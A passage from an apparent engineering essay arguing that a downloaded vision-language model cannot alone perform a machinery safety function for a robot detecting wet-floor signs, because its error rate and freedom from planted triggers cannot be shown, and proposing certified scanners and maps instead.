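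A constraint extractor is nowhere near this level. If the model gives three answers per approach and makes only ordinary errors, CORE's map would mark the floor around a sign as open about 6% of the time. A robot that passed ten such signs in a ten-hour day would fail about 0.06 times an hour, or 60,000 times the limit. The comparison is rough because the limit mainly concerns faults in components. For software, the standards rely on a written specification and on evidence that developers built and tested the program against it. Nobody has such a specification for how Gemma 3 recognises hazards, and the integrator cannot reconstruct one from a downloaded file.

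The Machinery Regulation does not ban neural networks from safety functions, but a downloaded vision-language model could not perform one alone today, because the manufacturer could not show that its error rate was low enough or that nobody had planted a trigger. A more defensible design assigns the safety functions to a certified scanner, a speed limit and the surveyed map, and lets the model add further restrictions. The risk assessment must then treat wet floors as if the model were absent. If the remaining risk is too high, the integrator needs a tagged sign or a closed corridor, because a better model score would not change the assessment.
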